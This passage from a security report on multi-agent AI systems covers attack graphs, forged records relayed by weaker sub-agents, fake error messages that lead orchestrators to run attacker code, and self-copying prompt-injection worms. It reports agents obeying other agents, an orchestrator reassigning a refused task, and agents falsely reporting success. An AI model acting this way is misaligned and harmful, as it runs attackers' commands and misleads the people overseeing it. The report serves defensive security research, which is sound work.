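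Hardy traced the loss, which involved no break-in, to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the company, with no way to mark which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy favoured replacing file names with capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and give permission to use it. A customer with no right to change the billing file has no token for it to give the compiler, so the trick fails.

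Agents are in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. HashiCorp's *Before you build agentic AI, understand the confused deputy problem*, a vendor's article, notes that chains of agents often use their own permissions instead of the requester's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways the agents' case differs from the compiler's. A model's decisions depend on wording and partly on chance. Authority is spread over people, operators, sub-agents and services. The hostile request arrives inside an email or a document instead of as an explicit command.

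In an example from the same work, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message, from a stranger, requests a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the read-only limit, and the sub-agent's payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can check who is calling it, but it cannot check that the request came from a stranger's email.

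An attack graph for agents therefore needs arrows for influence as well as for permission. If one agent can write text that another acts on, the graph needs an arrow from the first to the second, whatever permissions their accounts have. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) includes a demonstration in which an untrusted search agent messaged the other agents in a household system to ask for help unlocking the front door, and the agent in charge of the smart lock unlocked it. A map of permissions alone would show no path from the search agent to the door.

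### Four agents, worked through

Once engineers have a map, they can assign a probability to each arrow. NIST gives the simplest case, a path of three steps that an attacker completes with chances of 80%, 90% and 10%. Multiplying these gives a 7.2% chance of completing the whole path. With several agents, the calculation must also account for the chance that an attacker compromises each one directly.

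The fleet and numbers in this example are invented. An employee has connected an unapproved meeting assistant, which attackers have a 20% chance of compromising in a year. The assistant sends notes to a help-desk agent, which passes requests to a coding agent. The coding agent can change what a payments agent does. The yearly chance of attackers compromising an agent directly is 2% for the help-desk agent, 1% for the coding agent and 0.5% for the payments agent. A compromise has a 50% chance of spreading from the assistant to the help-desk agent, a 30% chance of spreading from the help-desk agent to the coding agent, and a 20% chance of spreading from the coding agent to the payments agent.

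An agent stays safe only if it escapes both a direct attack and one that arrives from its neighbour. If its direct risk is p, its neighbour's total risk is T and the chance of crossing is t, its own total risk is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − tT), assuming that these events are independent. Working along the chain:

1. **Help desk.** A compromise arrives from the assistant with probability 0.20 × 0.5 = 10%. The total risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 11.8%.
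2. **Coding agent.** A compromise arrives from the help desk with probability 0.118 × 0.3 = 3.54%. The total risk is 1 − (0.99 × 0.9646) = 4.50%.
3. **Payments agent.** A compromise arrives from the coding agent with probability 0.0450 × 0.2 = 0.90%. The total risk is 1 − (0.995 × 0.9910) = 1.40%.

The payments agent looked like the safest of the four, and most of its risk comes from the others. The company can now compare repairs by running the calculation again with one agent or one link taken out:

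| | Help desk | Coding agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11.8% | 4.5% | 1.40% |
| Remove the meeting assistant | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.82% |
| Cut the link from help desk to coding agent | 11.8% | 1.0% | 0.70% |
| Cut the link from coding agent to payments agent | 11.8% | 4.5% | 0.50% |

Cutting the link between the help desk and the coding agent protects the payments agent more than removing the assistant, which is the weakest agent. If the company removes the assistant, an attacker can still compromise the help desk directly and go on from there. Cutting the link stops attacks that start at either the assistant or the help desk, even though the assistant stays poorly secured. Cutting the last link protects the payments agent even more, if the company can do without that link.

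The result does not depend on the particular numbers. As long as the assistant's only route to the payments agent runs through that link, cutting it protects the payments agent at least as well as removing the assistant does. But if the help desk holds customers' records, removing the assistant should come first, since that lowers the help desk's risk from 11.8% to 2%.

The result depends on whether the map is complete. Suppose the coding agent also reads the assistant's meeting notes, but nobody has recorded this connection, and a compromise spreads through it with probability 0.3. The payments agent's actual risk is then 2.40%. Cutting the link between the help desk and the coding agent lowers it only to 1.88%, while removing the assistant still lowers it to 0.82%. A company is least likely to have recorded the connections of an unapproved agent, so there is a good case for removing such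 an agent even when, according to the map, cutting a link would lower the risk more.

### Tracing an attack from entry to harm

The calculation represents every link as a number, but doesn't specify what crosses the link or what harm results. In their Johns Hopkins review, Yang and colleagues offer a way to write this down by describing an attack in three parts.

The review's description of an attack starts with the attacker's position. The attacker may be an outsider who controls content the agents read, a user, someone who controls one of the agents, or someone who controls shared machinery such as the orchestrator or the message router. The description then covers the interfaces the attack crosses, which are of six kinds: where material enters the system, where a message passes between agents, where something goes into storage and affects a later step, where an agent uses or delegates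 authority, where a group of agents commits to a decision, and where a monitor checks or intervenes. The description ends with the failure of the whole system, which the review sorts into seven categories. These include influence that spreads beyond where it entered, confidential information that reaches the wrong party, and authority that an agent uses outside its original purpose.

In the attack they use as a running example, outside content enters the system, trusted agents relay it as messages, and an agent that can write code or send email acts on it. Each step can look proper, because the system is supposed to read outside content, the task the middle agents pass on looks reasonable, and the last agent is allowed to take instructions from the agent next to it. To see the violation, someone has to trace the request back to its origin and compare the action with what the user had authorised.

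The theft from the sales department fits the same scheme, except that the stranger's request travelled through a stored file instead of a direct message. A filter on messages between agents would therefore have missed it, and deleting the stranger's email would not have removed the summary already in the folder.

Yang and colleagues also use the scheme to judge experiments and defences. In mapping reach, it is mainly useful because it requires whoever draws a path to state where it ends, since an odd sentence in an agent's summary is not yet a loss. The scheme also shows why blocking one crossing may achieve little, since the attacker may have another route to the same harm, as with the database server that had three. It does not estimate how likely any path is. The review also describes a chain in which spreading influence leads to misused authority and then to leaked secrets, but it pieced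 this together from separate studies and does not claim that any one of them demonstrates the full chain.

### Attack graphs built for agents

Some researchers have begun to automate this work. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, a program that builds attack graphs for ordinary networks, to groups of agents. An engineer gives the program facts, such as which agent takes the user's input, which agent passes results to which, which can reach the internet, which model each one runs on and that model's weaknesses. Rules then state what follows from the facts. One rule makes an agent vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes the user's input, runs on a model with a known weakness of the right kind and has no filter on its input. Another extends this to the next agent if that agent can reach the internet and also runs on a weak model. The program applies the rules until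 they yield nothing new, as engineers do by hand with the four lists.

The team tried this on an email responder and on a trip planner made of three agents. In the trip planner, a travel request included an instruction to favour a certain blog. The first agent passed the instruction on, the second read text hidden on the blog, and the third added a stop the attacker had chosen to the itinerary. The graph reproduced the attack in three steps. This shows that an attack graph can represent how one agent's weakness becomes another's. But the researchers had written the rules with this scenario in mind, so the test does not show that the method would find an attack nobody had thought of.

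The scoring is less precise than the graph. Gandhi and colleagues use the number of an agent's connections to estimate how much damage it could do, so an agent with ten trivial connections would score higher than a payments agent with one. When several routes lead to the same goal, their method keeps the score of the riskiest route instead of combining them. Two independent routes that each have a 10% chance of success would score 10%, although an attacker who tries both has a 19% chance.

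A trip planner is also very different from a company's fleet of agents. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems and found only two that represent how the steps of an attack depend on each other: *ATAG*, and Agent-BOM, which reconstructs the dependencies from records of what agents did. Research on ordinary networks has far more data to use. *SENTINEL-RL* describes a standard dataset with 58 days of real activity by 12,425 users, including the actions of a team hired to attack the network.

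### Where the method is weak

Attack graphs suit systems whose connections are already recorded. In the *Heat-ray* study, a directory listed the administrator rights, which hardly changed during the eight and a half days of data. An orchestrator may decide in the middle of a task which sub-agents to start and what to give them, so a map can miss agents that start only a few hours after it is drawn. Engineers can map every connection the settings permit, which overstates an agent's reach, or only the connections that appear in the logs, which leaves out any that an attacker could use but no agent has used yet. A short-lived sub-agent can also leave a note in shared memory that influences another agent after the sub-agent has shut down. Research has hardly examined systems whose agents change during a task, and 42 of the 44 evaluations kept the set of agents fixed throughout.

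Whether a message will steer an agent is harder to establish than whether an account has administrator rights on a machine, because it depends on the wording, the model and everything else the agent has read. A cautious engineer will therefore draw an arrow wherever free text can pass. Since agents exchange free text nearly everywhere, the map may show every agent reaching every other, which doesn't help the company decide what to repair first. The map becomes useful again where the company restricts what a link can carry. If the help desk can send the coding agent only a ticket number and a category from a fixed list, an attacker may still send the wrong number but can't add an instruction.

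The probabilities are the weakest part. One source is attack success rates from published tests, and *ATAG* uses a database of 44 records based on three papers and the team's own attacks. Yang and colleagues warn that studies count success in different ways, so a 60% rate may refer to different events in different studies. A rate per attempt is also a poor guide to the risk over a year in which the attacker can keep trying. If an attacker gets five independent attempts at each link in the four-agent example, a crossing chance of 0.3 becomes 0.83, and the payments agent's total risk rises from 1.40% to 12.7%.

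The comparison between repairs is more reliable than the totals. With five attempts at each link, removing the assistant lowers the payments agent's risk to 2.3%, and cutting the link between the help desk and the coding agent lowers it to 1.2%. A company that has found all the connections can therefore use such a calculation to choose between repairs, even if it puts little trust in the percentages.

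## Experiments: a weaker agent passes its errors on

### Taking the connection away

A forged file that fools an orchestrator with three sub-agents might also have fooled the orchestrator working alone, so researchers need to repeat the attack with the connection removed. Yang and colleagues, who propose this test, describe four roles that interaction can play in a failure:

- An inherited failure stays about the same without the connection.
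- An amplified failure can happen without the connection, but the connection makes it more likely, longer-lasting or more harmful.
- A failure created by combination disappears without the connection, as the theft of the sales department's contracts does.
- An inherently multi-agent failure concerns something that exists only between agents. For example, two agents that are supposed to check each other might secretly cooperate, which a single agent cannot do. Here researchers have to keep the agents connected and change how they interact.

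Few published tests include the comparisons a company would need to tell whether connecting agents caused a failure. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 21 looked at inherited or amplified failures, but only six of those also ran the attack on a single agent. Of the 36 evaluations that looked at failures with no single-agent counterpart, 12 varied the connection they were studying. The rest show only that a system can fail.

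### A forged record and a cheaper reader

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, by Keegan Wang and Anantika Mannby, does make the comparison. They used 180 short fictional facts, such as who designed the "Velra compact", which no model could have learned in training. Each fact came with a question and two possible answers. The agents had to find the record of each fact in a folder of files, where Wang and Mannby had planted a forgery supporting the wrong answer alongside the genuine record. A careful reader could notice that the forgery was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked the catalogue line that all the genuine records had.

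The experiments used several kinds of forgery. A "correction" is a notice that someone has amended the earlier record. A "gloss" is a note, supposedly from a senior archivist, claiming that people have misread that record. "Volume" means several later documents that repeat the false version, and "stacked" combines all three. A run counted as a failure if the agent answered correctly without the forgery but gave the forger's answer with it.

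Wang and Mannby ran the test in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, without modifying either. Both products let an orchestrator send sub-agents to search through files. In Claude Code, the orchestrator ran on Opus 5 and the sub-agent on the cheaper Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they ran on GPT-5.6-sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6-terra. The table gives the number of failures in 180 runs, with a dash where there was no test:

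| Product and forgery | Strong model reads the files | Cheaper model reads the files | Strong model delegates to cheaper one | Strong model delegates to its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gloss | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, gloss | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, stacked | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
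| Codex, volume | 0 | – | 0 | – |

In the first three rows, the strong model almost never accepted a forgery it read itself, but it often accepted one that reached it through a cheaper, weaker sub-agent. Two controls show that the failures came from the combination of a forgery and a weaker sub-agent. When the folder contained no forgery, delegation led to no failures in 180 runs of either product, so the handover alone did not garble the facts. When the sub-agent ran on the same strong model as the orchestrator, there was one failure in 540 runs.

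Wang and Mannby found a similar pattern in a small program they wrote so that they could control every part. Five pairings of a strong orchestrator with a weaker sub-agent failed in 553 of 900 runs, while three pairings of equals failed in 11 of 540. They also tried stacked forgeries in an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive. Strong models made no mistakes in 59 runs when they read alone, but 32 of 60 runs failed when they delegated.

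The connection plays a different one of the four roles depending on which model the system is compared with. Delegation amplified the gloss attack twentyfold compared with Opus 5 working alone, but compared with Haiku 4.5 working alone, the system only inherited a weakness that Haiku already had. A company that wants to save money by adding cheaper sub-agents should compare the system with the strong model working alone, because that is the setup it would be giving up.

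### What the sub-agent leaves out

Claude Code keeps the sub-agents' reports, so Wang and Mannby could read what reached the orchestrator. When Opus 5 read the stacked forgeries itself, it pointed out the missing catalogue line in all 180 runs. When Haiku read them, its reports included such a warning in only 96 of the 180 runs. The system accepted the forgery in 54 of the 84 runs without a warning and in 21 of the 96 with one. The lost warnings cannot explain all the failures, because Opus 5 still accepted some forgeries after receiving a warning, and in the gloss runs the failure rate did not differ significantly between reports with and without one.

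Delegation also made the orchestrator check less. With the stacked forgeries, it averaged 6.3 rounds of tool use when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegating removes the occasion to check, but they call this a hypothesis because they did not vary the checking separately. Models also accepted the same false report more often when it arrived as a sub-agent's result (102 of 120 runs) than when it arrived as a message from a peer (18 of 39).

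They also simulated a relay of three agents. An attacker tried to talk a worker into the wrong answer to a question, the worker wrote a report, and an aggregator answered the question from the report without seeing the source. They tried five models as the aggregator, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. With an honest worker, the aggregators made no errors in 780 runs. When the attacker had fooled the worker, the aggregators repeated the error in 751 of 757 runs.

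A careful person in the aggregator's place would probably have repeated the error too, because the question was about an invented fact and the aggregator had only one report to go on. When Wang and Mannby gave the aggregators the source record along with the report, the errors fell to 0 in 780, even though the attacker fooled the workers as often as before. This result is more informative, because it shows that the aggregators could judge the evidence once they had it.

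Simple precautions also reduced failures in a real product. Without them, the system failed in 15 of 40 runs. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3 of 40, a warning that the folder might be unreliable reduced it to 1, and instructing the orchestrator to read the record itself reduced it to 0. These numbers are too small to rank the precautions, and nobody tried to write a forgery that would get past them.

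### How closely safety tracks the weakest agent

Wang and Mannby's conclusion that safety largely tracks the least safe model is Varian's weakest-link case, but their own results support a weaker claim.

They measured the cheaper model alone in only three of the eleven combinations of product and forgery they tested. With the two glosses, the system failed almost as often as the cheaper model, 20 times compared with 22 and 44 times compared with 58. With the stacked forgeries in Claude Code, Haiku alone failed 136 times and the system 75 times, about halfway between Haiku and Opus, so an orchestrator that never saw the files still made the system considerably safer than Haiku alone.

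Of the 20 facts that Claude Code got wrong with the gloss, Haiku, the cheaper model, had got 15 right when working alone. Some of this is chance, since 13% of repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed. Still, a company could not reliably predict which questions the system would get wrong by testing the cheaper model alone.

The precautions are stronger evidence against the claim that the weakest agent alone decides the outcome. They reduced the failure rate from 38% to between 0% and 8% with the cheaper model still in place.

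Some forgeries also fooled the strong model directly. GPT-5.6-sol, reading alone, accepted the correction in 172 of 180 runs, so a better sub-agent would hardly have made Codex safer against it. In all nine combinations where the forgery had its two flaws, strong models reading alone failed in 331 of 1,980 runs, or 17%. Wang and Mannby mention almost no failures in over 1,000 runs in their summary, but that total covers only four of the combinations. When they removed the flaws from the correction, the models accepted it nearly every time, with or without delegation. A weak sub-agent therefore matters most for forgeries that the orchestrator would catch and the sub-agent would miss.

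That range differs between products. Repeating the false version in several documents had no effect in Codex, but it caused the 553 failures in Wang and Mannby's own program. All the systems they tested resisted a planted document that gave the agent an explicit order. The attack also failed in a code repository, perhaps because an agent there can check a claim with a single search.

The weakest agent is also hard to identify. In a simulated test of 18 models, those that most readily accepted a forged document tended to be the least likely to accept a colleague's unsupported claim. Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted the forged document and never the claim, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the document 9% of the time and the claim 43% of the time. Replacing either model with the other would reduce one vulnerability and increase the other.

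Finally, Wang and Mannby forced the orchestrators to delegate. In Claude Code they removed the orchestrator's file tools, and in Codex they told it to use a sub-agent. They say this is realistic because both products recommend delegation for searching many files. But an orchestrator that keeps its file tools may delegate a search and then open the important record itself, and the experiment does not show how often that happens.

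### Teams that are weaker than their members

A team can be unsafe even when all its agents run on the same model. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, gave harmful requests to a single GPT-4o agent and to five kinds of team made up of GPT-4o agents. Three teams had an orchestrator, and in the other two the agents handed work directly to each other. The requests came from four collections: RedCode (running dangerous code), ASB (harmful instructions added to an ordinary request), SafeArena (misuse of websites) and AgentHarm (misuse of tools). This table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each system carried out in full:

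| | RedCode | ASB | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5 | 81.5 | 46.0 | 57.3 |
| Magentic-One, orchestrator | 83.7 | 92.5 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| LangGraph, orchestrator | 52.8 | 75.6 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
| OpenAI Agents, orchestrator | 69.8 | 70.7 | – | – |
| Swarm, no orchestrator | 73.0 | 99.0 | 15.9 | 65.9 |
| LangGraph, no orchestrator | 24.5 | 84.0 | 17.6 | 27.6 |

The table leaves out the OpenAI team's result on AgentHarm because the percentages for its four possible outcomes add up to 113, so at least one of them is wrong. In seven of the other 18 comparisons, the team carried out more harmful requests than the single agent, and in eleven it carried out fewer. Some of the lower figures are due more to failed attempts than to refusals. On RedCode, for example, the LangGraph team without an orchestrator started on another 41% of the requests but failed to finish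 them.

Arora and colleagues also traced where in each system a refusal happened or got lost. The weak links they found were mostly faulty handovers between agents. Magentic-One's orchestrator gave its web-browsing agent one small step at a time, such as opening a page or clicking a button, and the agent could not tell from a single step that the whole task was harmful. In 66% of Magentic-One's SafeArena runs, no agent objected. Magentic-One also had no instruction to stop if its planner declined to make a plan, so it passed the task to its sub-agents anyway. On AgentHarm, the sub-agents stopped 52% of the requests and the planner only 3%. Occasionally an orchestrator ignored a sub-agent's refusal and gave the job to another sub-agent.

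The location of the weak link depended on the model. The planners in the LangGraph and OpenAI teams stopped most AgentHarm requests when they ran on GPT-4o. With the smaller Qwen3-30B, they stopped far fewer, and the sub-agents stopped more. A company that switches models may therefore have to move its safety check.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing browser tasks between specialised agents made a system much more likely to complete harmful ones. A single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of harmful tasks and an orchestrator with one sub-agent completed 5%, but an orchestrator with two specialised sub-agents completed 38%. The specialist team also did slightly better than the single agent on ordinary tasks (95% against 93%), so a company that tested only performance would have preferred the less safe team.

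The worst arrangement depended on the task. In the browser tasks, four specialists under an orchestrator completed 31% of the harmful tasks, compared with 16% for four specialists working in a chain. In the coding tasks, the chain was worse, at 42.5% compared with 17.5%. The newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the harmful coding tasks, so better safety training seems to remove much of this weakness. But Hagag and colleagues found that simple delegation made strong models less safe in tasks that involved controlling a desktop computer.

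Connecting agents can also stop an attack. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), two known attacks succeeded against single agents 37% to 77% of the time, but never against three multi-agent systems. However, the single agents and the multi-agent systems ran on different software, which may also have affected the results.

In the experiments by Arora and Hagag and their colleagues, the attacker is the user, so the experiments do not test how a weak member affects a team. But they are evidence against treating the weakest-link claim as an exact rule. Every agent in the browser team ran on a model that completed 10% of the harmful tasks alone, but the team completed 38%, which made it less safe than any of its members.

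### Where the faulty agent sits

Other researchers have put one faulty agent into a team and varied the team's structure. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, did this with six systems that wrote code, solved maths problems, translated sentences and judged texts. They either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or intercepted its messages and inserted errors. The other agents did not know. The average loss, on a scale of 100 points, depended on the structure:

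| Structure | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy, in which one agent oversees others that also talk to each other | 5.5 |
| Flat team, in which all the agents talk to each other | 10.5 |
| Chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to its top agent, which sees several versions of the same answer and can notice when one is wrong. An agent at the end of a chain sees only what the previous agent sends. The explanation fits Wang and Mannby's relay, where a second source removed all the errors. But Huang and colleagues tested only two systems with each structure, and the systems also differ in how many agents they have and how those agents divide the work, so the exact ranking may not hold for other teams.

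The task mattered about as much as the structure. One faulty agent lowered the score by 22.6 points in writing code but only 4.7 in translation, where a small error rarely ruins the result. Faults also lowered scores more in agents that assign tasks than in agents that carry them out. In a two-agent coding team, the score was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was.

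Sometimes an inserted error improved the result. In one case, another agent noticed the error and asked for a correction, and the coding agent fixed an older bug at the same time. Subtle errors were more dangerous because no agent asked about them. All six systems could be misled by a code comment claiming the bug had already been fixed, much as the orchestrators accepted a supposed archivist's note.

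Huang and colleagues then added two checks to a three-agent chain that writes code. They told each agent to challenge the work it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected every message. The chain scored 76.2 without a faulty agent, 43.3 with one, and 75.0 with the faulty agent and both checks. The checks therefore recovered 96.4% of the loss. Here too, the team stopped depending on its weakest agent even though that agent had not improved.

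Losses in newer work are smaller. *TopoDIM* (2026) instructed one randomly chosen agent to write failing answers to programming problems. The score of a debating team with fixed connections fell by 1.2 points, and the score of a team that adapts its connections to the task fell by 0.3 points. The agents ran on GPT-OSS 120B, which is much newer than the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o that Huang and colleagues used. The teams and the sabotage also differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

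*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number from its comparison of 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Agents that worked separately and had their answers joined without checking amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. But this factor estimates the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not how many more mistakes a team makes. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Once the analysis took other features of the teams into account, the amplification factor had no significant effect on performance by itself.

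Studies disagree about whether a weak orchestrator or a weak sub-agent does more harm. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs in which a planner gives instructions to an executor, on tasks such as banking and managing a calendar. A pair with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and the weak Gemini 2.0 Flash as executor completed about 50% of the tasks. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, the pair completed only about 30%, even when the executor was the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kim and colleagues found the reverse in web research, where teams with strong sub-agents did better than teams with a strong orchestrator in all three model families tested.

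The difference probably comes from the tasks. In web research, the sub-agents read the sources and the orchestrator has to rely on their reports, as in the experiments with forged records. In banking or calendar tasks, an executor is unlikely to succeed if the plan is wrong. If this explanation is right, a company should put its strongest model wherever the other agents would find an error hardest to notice, which may not be at the top.

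### What invented facts can tell a company

Invented facts make errors easier to trace. No model knows the answers beforehand, so a wrong answer must come from what the agent read or what another agent told it. Wang and Mannby's experiment shows that a cheap sub-agent can undo a strong orchestrator's precautions in products that companies already use, and that an attacker only needs to put a file where an agent will read it.

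The failure rates apply only to the forgeries and questions tested. Wang and Mannby designed forgeries that only a careful reader would catch, because easier or harder ones would not have shown a difference between the models. The 42% failure rate with the stacked forgeries therefore doesn't estimate how often a real forgery would succeed. The orchestrators also had no background knowledge to check a report against. An agent that has worked with a company's invoices for months might notice that a supplier's bank details have suddenly changed. A wrong answer about the Velra compact also does no harm, because no agent or employee acts on it.

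The models are also out of date. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which produced most of the results on team structure and lost refusals, are long outdated. Opus 5, Haiku 4.5 and the two GPT-5.6 models are much more recent, but newer versions have replaced them. A better cheap model would probably catch these forgeries, but as long as it is less careful than the orchestrator, an attacker could look for subtler ones that only the orchestrator would catch.

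A company can repeat the comparison with its own agents, using a copy of one of its folders, some harmless false records and a list of questions. It would run each question with and without the sub-agent. Wang and Mannby's runs cost about 28 cents each, so running 180 questions both ways would cost roughly $100.

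## Experiments: a hijacked agent gives orders to others

The forged records in Wang and Mannby's experiment misled an orchestrator, but an attacker who wants to run a program on a company's computer needs an agent to act. If the agent that reads the attacker's email lacks permission to run the program, the request has to reach an agent that has it. In the sales department, the mail reader's summary carried the request to the file sender, which had no sign that it came from a stranger.

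The attacker doesn't have to break into the channel between the agents, because the compromised agent passes the request on through its normal messages, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The survey also reports that sub-agents typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them, so an attacker who manipulates the orchestrator can use every agent below it.

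### A fake error message

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks on the reports that agents use to coordinate. An orchestrator uses these reports to check whether each step worked, and a good one tries another way when a step fails. In the simplest test, a user asks a team of agents to show the contents of a file. The attacker has put a fake error message in the file, claiming that it will open only if it is run as a program. The file-reading agent reports the error, and the orchestrator tries to finish the user's task by telling a code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

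Triedman and colleagues say that the file-reading agent launders the attacker's request, so the orchestrator receives it as the trusted output of a trusted agent. This is a case of Hardy's confused deputy.

They tested three open-source toolkits for building teams of agents: AutoGen, with three ways of choosing which agent acts next, Crew AI and MetaGPT. For each combination of system and model, they tried three fake errors and two wordings of the user's request, ten times each. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a malicious web page got the team to run the attacker's code. The last column is for three prompt injections from earlier research, and a dash means there is no result:

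| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Earlier injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 | 0 |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 | – |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 | 1 |
| Crew AI | 62 | 43 | – | – | 0 |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 | 0 |

Triedman and colleagues report averages of 45% to 64% for the five systems. For every system except Crew AI, the reported average is lower than the mean of their figures for each model. Those means range from 49% to 77%.

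GPT-4o never ran such code when the user openly asked for it, and it refused outright 72% of the time. Its safety training covered the open request but not the same code presented as a way to get past an error. Having the agents act in a fixed order, with no orchestrator choosing who goes next, did not help either.

Some agents recognised the danger, but their teams went ahead anyway. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings next to the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run it. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the code, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version. It added a comment that nobody should run the code, but a third agent ran it. A company that had tested each agent for refusals would have had little warning of either failure.

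These experiments do not show whether the connection between agents caused the failure. Triedman and colleagues compared different attacks on the same teams, but they do not report giving the fake error to a single agent that could both read files and run code. The attack might have worked on that agent too. By the test that Yang and colleagues propose, the results show only that dividing the work failed to stop the attack, not that it caused the failure.

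### Whether a model obeys another agent more readily

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, came closer to that comparison by sending the same harmful commands to 18 models by three routes. In the first, a user typed the command. In the second, an agent looked up a document that contained the command as hidden text. In the third, one agent read the document and asked a second agent with command-line access to run the command. An attack succeeded if it installed malware on a test machine.

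Seventeen models installed it when the instruction came from the user, 15 when it came from the document and all 18 when it came from the other agent. In the second and third set-ups, the user still got a correct answer to an ordinary question and saw nothing wrong.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) still quotes older results from this work, with success rates of 41.2% for direct injection, 52.9% for documents and 82.4% for requests from another agent, which would fit 7, 9 and 14 of 17 models. By those figures, models were twice as likely to obey another agent as a user. In the revised results, the difference is one model, Llama 4, which refused the user but obeyed the agent. Three models refused the document but obeyed the agent, so there is still some evidence that a request gains credibility when an agent passes it on, but it is much weaker than the 82.4% figure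 implied.

Lupinacci and colleagues tried each route up to 18 times per model and counted a model as vulnerable if one attempt worked, so the 100% result also doesn't mean that the models always obeyed. The second agent's only job was to carry out what the first one asked, so its obedience is partly a result of the experiment's design.

Lupinacci and colleagues also ran a test in which the extra agent made the system safer. They replaced the command line with a tool meant only for checking network connections and retested three of the models. An attacker could still insert a harmful command into the tool when the request came from a user or a document. When the request came through another agent, all three models picked out the network address they needed and dropped the rest. With a file-search tool that can also start other programs, the attack through another agent again worked on all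 three. They conclude that models treat having a tool as permission to use it, which would mean that the second agent's tools matter more than its judgement.

### Instructions that copy themselves

The attacks described so far end once they reach an agent with the right tool. If the attack text also includes an instruction for each agent to pass it on, it can spread like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

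Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested how an attacker's instructions spread through small teams of agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. To steal data, the instructions had to get from an agent that read outside documents to one that could open a database, and then to one that could write code and send the data out. When each agent saw only part of the message history, instructions rarely got past the second agent unless they copied themselves. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the attack, but once compromised it carried out the attacker's instructions more accurately.

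In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested an attack on email assistants that search a user's stored mail when they write a new message. An attacker sends an email containing self-copying text. The assistant stores the email, finds it again while drafting another, and copies the text into the draft along with private information from other messages. The recipient's assistant then stores that email too. In the laboratory, the text compromised about one new assistant for every five emails an assistant wrote.

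Cohen and colleagues built the email application themselves and tested it on published emails from the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the test shows a worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email. The attack needs no click from the user, but the assistant must store, find and process the message automatically.

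The strongest recent test, *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people already use, on an isolated network. The attacker sends a message that gets one agent to add steps to the file of instructions it loads at every start. From then on, the agent carries out the attacker's task each time it starts and passes the message to other agents in shared channels. A trial counted as a success only if the agent stored the instructions, carried out the task and passed the message on.

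The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 84% with the model MiniMax-M2.5 to 40% with Kimi K2.5. On Kimi K2.5, the success rate rose from 22% with a single attempt to 40% with up to three. The attack worked in 82% of trials through a recommended plugin, 55% through instructions sent directly as text, and 51% through a link to a web page.

An agent can spread the instructions without doing visible harm itself. Kimi K2.5 stored them in 65% of trials and passed them on in 55%, but carried out the harmful task in only 48%, because it often blocked the command at the next start. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers, and a company that looked only for harmful actions would miss them.

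### When an infection grows

Whether self-copying text spreads through a fleet depends mainly on how many other agents each compromised agent passes it to, on average, before someone cleans it up. The infection can grow if that average is above one and dies out if it is below one.

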